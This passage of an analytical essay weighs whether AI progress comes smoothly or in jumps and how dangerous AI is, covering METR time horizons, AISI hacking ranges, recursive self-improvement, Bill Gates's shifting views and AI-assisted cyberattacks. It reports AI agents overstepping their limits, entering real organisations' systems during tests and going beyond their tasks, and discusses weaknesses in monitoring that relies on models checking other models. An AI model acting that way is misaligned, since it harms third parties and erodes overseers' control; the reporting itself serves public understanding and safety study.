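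Later work supports each side in part. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, so text prediction, the underlying measure, improves smoothly. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until models reached a certain threshold in text prediction, and then rose, even under metrics that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that training small models directly on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used this to forecast the scale at which models would acquire it without that training.

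Some, but not all, jumps in AI capabilities result from how tests are scored, and researchers can predict at least a few jumps. The argument that jumps depend on the metric also doesn't settle which metric people should care about. For a bank transfer, all-or-nothing scoring makes sense because one wrong digit makes the whole transfer wrong.

### A task of twenty steps

The same arithmetic applies to agents. The table shows results for a 20-step task in which any mistake spoils the result and mistakes are independent. The last column is for a hypothetical insurer whose staff take 40 minutes to settle a claim by hand. When an agent handles the claims, staff spend five minutes checking each one and redo those it got wrong.

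| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length of task completed half the time | Staff time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps | 12 minutes |

At 80% reliability the agent wastes the staff's time, and at 90% it makes almost no difference. The insurer starts to gain once the agent completes more than one claim in eight. A manager would reasonably reject the agent at 88% but might buy it at 92%. At 99% the insurer needs less than a third of the staff time it needed before.

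A jump in usefulness therefore matters even when the underlying gain is smooth, because employers and customers respond to finished tasks. The smoothness also matters, because someone who had tracked the reliability of single steps could have predicted the jump. Someone who had tracked only completed claims would have seen almost no change before it.

The steps in a real agent's task are not independent, as the table assumes. An agent that notices its own mistakes can do better than the table's figures, and one that misreads the policy at the start may get every later step wrong. Other technologies have thresholds of this kind too. For example, home internet connections improved for years before they were fast enough to stream films, and video shops then closed.

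### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for an hour or that it could replace an employee for an hour.

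In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a very large jump was possible that year because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but none had come by then.

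*METR Time Horizons* later calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of one by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

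The nearest thing to a jump in this series came early in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, stood at about five hours. METR soon put Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With a doubling time of four months, that increase would have taken five months. The jump is small and may not be real, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to tell the best models apart.

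The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those task times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

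A doubling in time horizon is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether a new model is a big leap or a small one. Time horizons use a familiar unit, hours, but a two-week task may not be twice as hard as a one-week task. The 20-step example suggests that it often isn't. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can complete at a 50% success rate. Time horizons could therefore grow exponentially just because error rates fall by a steady percentage, without any new kind of ability.

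### Tasks without a checkable answer

A program can check the results of most of METR's tasks. Its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

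Figures from inside AI companies also support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times those of the tasks AI completes in practice at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The gap widened between June and October. This is strong evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of office work. It doesn't show that progress has stalled, because the tasks AI completed inside the companies were also getting longer, though more slowly than the chart implied.

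### Epoch AI's index

Any single set of tasks may be unrepresentative, so the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. It assigns each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, then adjusts both to best fit the results. Epoch can then compare two models that were never run on the same test, through other models that share tests with each. In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best models had gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that.

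Recent AI progress has accelerated rather than jumped, starting roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Spending also rose enormously in those years. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the acceleration is a change in kind or the result of larger budgets, and doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question. They are right, because the curves would look much the same in either case. Nordhaus's series also steepens around the Second World War, so a change of pace has a precedent in computing.

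### The Zero Energy test

The most abrupt recent result is in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22, only six more, but finished in three of its ten attempts.

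AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

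The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public products, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes. Nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because AISI switched off its safeguards as well.

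Another test of the same two generations suggests that the underlying gain was large but less abrupt. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. When breaking into a network requires a long chain of correct steps, gains of that size can take a model from always failing to always succeeding.

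The change from never succeeding to always succeeding is the one that matters to whoever runs such a network. It happened between one model and its successor, and no amount of testing GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy alone would have shown how close it was to succeeding.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a study of jumps in nearly forty technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which cut the time for a short message from days to hours; the first nuclear weapons in 1945; and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

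Jumps are rarer than this suggests, because the researchers concentrated on trends that people had proposed as likely examples of jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that most technologies advance smoothly because anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and it would have been worth having. Generative AI fits this pattern well so far, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were each useful or at least interesting before the next arrived.

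The ten exceptions had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, which released thousands of times as much per kilogram as TNT. The steamship Great Eastern, also on the list, was far bigger than any ship before it because its backers decided to pay for one that size. AI could jump for either reason, through a new method or one enormous training run.

By this measure, nothing in METR's series comes close to a jump, since Opus 4.6 was at most a few months ahead of the trend. But measuring jumps in years makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a model ten years ahead of the trend would have a time horizon ten billion times as long as expected. A model only one year ahead would not make AI Impacts' list, even if it could complete in a single run a task that takes a person most of a year, when the trend had predicted a month.

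### Recursive self-improvement

A much larger jump might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

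Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next arrives in nine months and the one after in under seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next takes 18 months and the one after 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

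Computing has had a feedback loop of this sort for decades. *When Machines Improve Machines* cites Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that run on its existing ones. Growth continued but did not explode. But Intel still needed hundreds of engineers for each design, and the case for a break from this pattern depends on AI replacing the people as well.

Automating the work of the last few researchers speeds up research more than automating the work of the first few thousand. If 10% of research must be done at human speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If that share falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times, and if it reaches zero, this limit disappears. Steady automation could therefore produce a steep rise in speed at the end, much as steady gains in reliability do in the 20-step task.

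### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

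In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario that some of them wrote. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

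One estimate is weak support for predicting an explosion in capabilities. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, METR saw several plausible interpretations of that evidence, and the speed comes from Anthropic's own capability index. A pace 1.7 times as fast is an acceleration, and the explosion is purely an extrapolation from it. Still, METR had access to the evidence and no product to sell, so its estimate deserves more weight than an outside forecast or a claim by Anthropic.

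The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving famous problems, because in both fields results can be checked and AI can practise thousands of times. He concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds back their use in other office jobs. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being unusually easy to automate. Training a small model and measuring its score is easy to check, but choosing which idea to spend a month of expensive computing on looks more like the judgement tasks on which METR found models weak.

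### Narayanan's reply

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan answered that they were conflating six things, each of which can happen without the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

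Narayanan cited software as a precedent. AI already wrote nearly all the code for many teams, and he observed that they shipped updates somewhat faster but still needed people, with no clear benefit yet for users. He also saw reason for doubt in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse by leading everyone to similar ideas.

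He also expects people to remain a bottleneck after AI can do every task that anyone can specify. They would still do the work between tasks, such as noticing that a project is answering the wrong question. If he is right, the human share of research never reaches zero, and the steep rise at the end never happens. He thinks this bottleneck is good for safety, and he would rather regulate a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, than limit computing power.

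METR's November estimate casts doubt on one step in this argument, because it suggests that automation at Anthropic had already sped up progress. Narayanan could reply that an internal index measures output, and that true progress becomes clear only in hindsight. That is a fair point about science, but it is weaker here. If models score higher on a company's tests because they can do more, people outside the company will feel the effects whether or not historians later call it progress.

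His distinction between the six things still holds, as does the difference between faster progress and an explosion. Thomas Kwa of METR likewise warns that a large increase in code output at Anthropic may not speed up research by the same amount.

### The November essays

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes both sides of this dispute and doubts that it should dominate discussions of AI safety. Much of the sceptical case he describes is about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. In terms of the doubling example, they think the work grows faster than AI's ability to do it.

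Smith also summarises *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), which argued in September that AI could automate only short stretches of research and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment has since weakened the claim that progress was not accelerating, but the claim about short stretches still fits Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google.

Smith has good reason to doubt the framing. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy, was an ordinary successor to an earlier model, and companies with similar networks have a security problem whether or not AI ever improves itself. An intelligence explosion would make such surprises larger and more frequent, so its likelihood matters, but companies can prepare for them without knowing how likely it is.

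*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), separates the direction of change from its speed and scale. Williams is sceptical that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world will arrive within a few years. But he thinks that none of the best sceptical arguments is decisive, and that they show only that these things will come more slowly, more unevenly or on a smaller scale. He also points to the forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved it in July 2025.

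That record should make sceptics less confident about what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence of how fast society will change, because people still have to put those abilities to use. Being right about direction is a modest achievement when the dispute is about timing. The 1964 warning about cybernation was arguably right about direction but wrong about the decade, and the timing mattered most to people looking for jobs in 1965. Williams's conclusion is more convincing as advice about risk. A sceptic who thinks an explosion within a few years has a 5% chance has good reason to prepare for one, because there would be little time to start once it came.

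## When a disruptive technology is also dangerous

A technology is disruptive if it causes large losses to existing firms, jobs or habits, but society as a whole can recover. It is dangerous if it can cause severe harm that is hard to reverse or that arrives faster than people can respond. People who worry about AI often worry about both, but the remedies differ. A town that loses its largest employer needs new jobs and temporary help, while a town below a cracked dam needs to evacuate.

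### Four tests for danger

Four questions help to show how dangerous a technology is:

1. Severity: how many people can it hurt, and how badly?
2. Reversibility: can anyone undo the harm afterwards?
3. Time: how long do people have to notice the harm and respond?
4. Intent: can the harm happen without anyone meaning it to?

Suppose thieves break into an insurer's network and lock its claims records. If the insurer has a good backup, it can restore them within a week or so. But if the thieves publish customers' medical histories, nobody can make those private again. The insurer may lose very little if it notices the intruders on the first day.

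Intent matters because police, courts and the threat of retaliation work by changing what people choose to do, so they are much less useful against harm that nobody intended.

Client-server and SaaS were disruptive but did not endanger the public. Wang Laboratories, which sold word processors and minicomputers to offices, went bankrupt in 1992 as customers moved to networks of PCs. Siebel Systems did very well selling client-server programs for tracking customers until Salesforce began renting out similar software over the web. Oracle bought Siebel in 2006 for a small fraction of its 2000 value. Many people lost jobs or savings at companies like these.

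Nuclear fission was dangerous before it changed any market. Scientists discovered it in December 1938, and in August 1945 two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Calder Hall in England, the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid on a large scale, did not open until 1956. Surveys of how many firms use AI, or how many jobs it has replaced, could likewise miss a danger that appears before the economic effects.

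### The Morris worm, the year 2000 bug and online crime

Earlier computing transitions had hazards too. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wanted it to spread quietly, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could have kept it out by faking a "yes", so Morris made it ignore a "yes" one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the computers could do little besides run them.

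The usual estimate, which began as a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The US General Accounting Office put the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris asked a friend to send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within a day or so. It was also lucky that the worm ran on only two types of computer and that Morris had not written it to delete anything.

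The year 2000 bug arose because programmers had saved storage by writing years with two digits. In 1999, an insurer's program would correctly calculate that a driver born in 1960 was 39 by subtracting 60 from 99. A year later, it would subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion correcting such errors.

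Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but a laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for almost five months and gave 154 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had known the deadline for years and could rehearse it by setting a test machine's clock forward. Italy and Russia spent far less on preparations and also had few problems, so some of the money spent elsewhere was probably wasted. But they also depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that foreign suppliers had already made.

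Online crime did the most damage of the three. In 2001, the fraud complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre passed on to police involved losses of $17.8 million. In 2024, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the centre. Some attacks also disrupted medical care. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address he had found in the worm's code.

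| Hazard | Severity | Reversibility | Time to respond | Possible without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Thousands of computers unusable for days | Almost complete | Hours | Yes, as Morris did not mean to cripple computers |
| Year 2000 bug | Possibly very wide, but small in practice | High, with exceptions such as Sheffield | Years | Yes |
| Online crime | Billions of dollars a year, and some risk to patients | Good for card fraud, poor for leaked data | Minutes to months | Rarely |

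Criminals who want money also have reasons to hold back, since they need banks that work and victims who can pay. American law limits a cardholder's loss from fraud on a stolen credit card to $50, so banks pay for most of the fraud and try hard to prevent it. Worldwide, card fraud costs less than seven cents for every $100 spent. The supply of skilled attackers was another limit, and the one AI is most likely to weaken. Breaking into a well-run network took weeks of expert work, and few people had both the skill and the wish to do it.

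### Bill Gates in 2023 and 2026

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, once used this history to argue that people could manage AI's risks. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, an essay from July 2023, Gates reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People have controlled the dangers of earlier inventions, such as cars, PCs and the internet, by adapting their laws and habits.
2. Most of AI's dangers resemble those earlier ones.
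3. Defenders can use AI too, for example to spot faked videos or to find security flaws before criminals do.
4. So people can manage AI's dangers as well.

"We've done it before," he wrote. He expected AI to change work as much as the PC had, but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. He opposed a pause in AI development because criminals would not pause, and he suggested a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. His argument covered only risks that were already present or soon would be. It left out AI that could learn any subject, which he thought might be a decade or a century away.

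By January 2026, Bill Gates was more worried. In his annual letter, quoted in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026), he considered a weapon designed with open-source AI a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He still described AI's dangers as risks that people needed to manage better.

His tone changed in August. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), Gates wrote that dealing with AI should be "the world's top priority". In *Guest essay*, a shortened version, he argues that comparisons with past innovations are misleading because no earlier technology could spread so quickly or think like a human. He writes that attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can fix weaknesses, and that nobody has managed to separate the harmful uses of these abilities from the harmless ones. He also changed his mind about slowing AI down.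 According to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* (2026), he would probably support a credible plan to do so worldwide but doesn't expect one.

Gates still thinks safety rules work. In a September interview reported in *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), he compared AI with drugs, aircraft and cars, all of which have to meet safety rules. In 2023 he credited rules such as speed limits and driving licences with making cars safer. But he now doubts that governments will introduce rules for AI in time. An executive order from June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests before release, but doesn't require it. Gates told GeekWire that he could not see what test result would count as a failure or what would happen after one.

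Faster invention cannot explain the change either, because in March 2023 he already expected AI innovations to come "much faster than what we experienced after the microprocessor breakthrough", according to Fortune (2023). The speed of AI adoption is a newer part of his case. Good Morning America reports that he contrasted it with the PC, which took 20 years to significantly change how people worked.

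The second premise changed most. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from December 2026, Gates calls the comparison with PCs and the internet "totally misleading" because AI is the first technology that can think like a human. This is close to the kind of AI he left out of the 2023 essay. The two essays therefore conflict less than they seem to, since he now thinks his earlier exception has become the main case. He has also largely given up the third premise, at least for cyberattacks over the next few years.

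Gates's reasons for the change vary in strength. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a close look at Claude Code shocked him because it was in some ways a better programmer than he was. His reaction is good evidence about programming, the subject he knows best, but weaker evidence about biology. He says that small groups can now design a new pathogen, which only nation states could do before. A design still has to work in a laboratory, and no known attack has used one.

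Gates also told GeekWire that AI companies had once said they would stop and think if AI reached certain danger thresholds, including easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. This is a serious charge against the companies if true, but they could cross a threshold without causing the harm.

Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* objects that Gates's forecast depends on a chain of assumptions. Models have to improve quickly, become reliable and surpass people at a wide range of mental work, robots have to do the same for physical work, and adoption has to be fast. If each of these five had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33%. The criticism works better against his forecast for jobs than against his warnings about attacks, because an attacker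 can break into a hospital's network without a robot or a model that makes no mistakes.

### Models that entered outside systems

AI systems caused some unintended harm in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests. It found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

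In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's president discussed that break-in and patterns across the industry before a US Senate subcommittee, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

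The known damage was small, so these incidents score low on severity. The time taken to detect them is more worrying. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This is some reassurance that such incidents are rare, but less than the size of the search might imply, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter picked out. The result therefore depends partly on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

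Software could cause unintended harm long before generative AI, as the Morris worm shows. But the worm carried out steps that Morris had written, and anyone who read the code could find the badly chosen number. Nobody wrote the steps that Claude took. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company can correct a network setting in an afternoon, but training a tendency out of a model and being sure that it has gone is much harder.

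### Faster and cheaper attacks

Criminals and hostile governments deliberately use AI to do harm. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches probably involved AI, though this is only a suspicion. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

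The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that AI has not yet given most attackers new methods. An organisation that installs updates promptly, keeps backups and requires a second proof of identity at login is still well protected.

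Cheaper attacks can still do far more damage in total. Suppose breaking into a small insurer takes $10,000 of skilled work, and the attacker can expect to make $5,000. Nobody out for money would bother. If an agent can do the same work for $200, every such insurer becomes worth attacking, even though the method hasn't changed. In AISI's hardest test, where conditions favoured the attacker, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Faster attacks also give defenders less time to notice an intruder.

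People had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to more than 1,400, even though most of the newly found flaws do no harm.

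The year's largest theft is weaker evidence of AI's danger than its size suggests. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. That is more than a third of the losses people reported to the FBI's crime centre in 2024, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI.

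### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These attacks were serious, but none was catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers models up to 15 July, assesses whether they might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. It separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods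 would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate of low risk depends more on its models' limited capabilities than on its safeguards, so the estimate will become less reliable as the models improve. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

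Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

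### Resilience or restriction

If AI is becoming more dangerous, governments can restrict the models or, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, make society more resilient to their misuse. One reason they give is that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. For instance, a company's accounts department and a thief might both ask for a persuasive email about a late payment, and the wording could be identical. A spam filter or a bank that checks unusual transfers can stop the thief whichever model wrote the email.

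Such defences also keep working after a restricted model leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzing, a method of finding flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input, as an encouraging precedent. Attackers can use it, but software makers can run it first and fix the flaws they find. Google's free fuzzing service had helped to fix more than 10,000 security flaws by 2023.

AI is already helping defenders in this way. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. But someone still has to fix the flaws that AI finds. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers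 had fixed about 4%. Some of the rest were probably recent or unimportant, but each is a possible way in for attackers until someone fixes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of slow diffusion implies that this problem is worse, because defences are technology too. A hospital that takes years to adopt an AI tool may be just as slow to replace an insecure system, while a criminal with an AI agent has no such delays. WannaCry succeeded because so many organisations had not installed a free update that had been available for two months.

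Resilience works best when harm is reversible and people have time to repair it. This is true of most cyberattacks, since victims can often restore their data and other organisations can fix the same vulnerability. Resilience is much less reliable against a pandemic. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines arrived extraordinarily fast, about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, yet by official counts more than 1.8 million people had died by the end of 2020. Better ventilation, disease monitoring and vaccine factories would save many lives in a future pandemic, but people would still die before the response took effect.

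The case for restriction is therefore strongest in biology. Gates wants mandatory monitoring of any model, including free ones, that can design new molecules. He would let people customise open-source models but run them only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there. That would be hard to enforce, because anyone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can run it in private. Restriction also hinders honest users. Gates himself complains that the filters on Anthropic's strongest models divert people with questions about cancer to smaller ones.

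The two approaches overlap. The tighter screening of biological orders that Narayanan prefers to a pause is also a restriction, on materials rather than the model. It may be easier to enforce, since every laboratory order has a source and a delivery address. In his letter to Congress, Gates asks for both kinds of measure. His seven steps include safety tests for powerful models and investment in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, according to *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026).

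### Present systems and expected ones

The case that AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous is based mostly on present systems. Attackers already use AI agents, which lower their costs and give victims less time to respond. So far the harm resembles that of earlier online crime on a larger scale, and people can reverse much of it. An attack that shut down a power grid for weeks would do a different kind of harm. The FBI's warning is a reason to prepare for one, but nobody has yet reported an attack like that using AI.

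Models also entered real systems during tests at several companies, which is evidence that AI can already do harm nobody intended. Predicting a catastrophe from this requires assuming that future models will be more capable, have access to something more important than a company's website, and keep going despite people's efforts to stop them. Gates's warning is also about future models. "As the models become more powerful, they could begin to act against our interests," he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*. He used to think of losing control as a problem for "many years from now" but is no longer sure.

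Biological weapons are an intermediate case. Gates says today's models can already help a small group design a pathogen, but the harm is still hypothetical, and the remaining obstacles are in the laboratory. Waiting to see an example would also do more harm here than with any of the other dangers.

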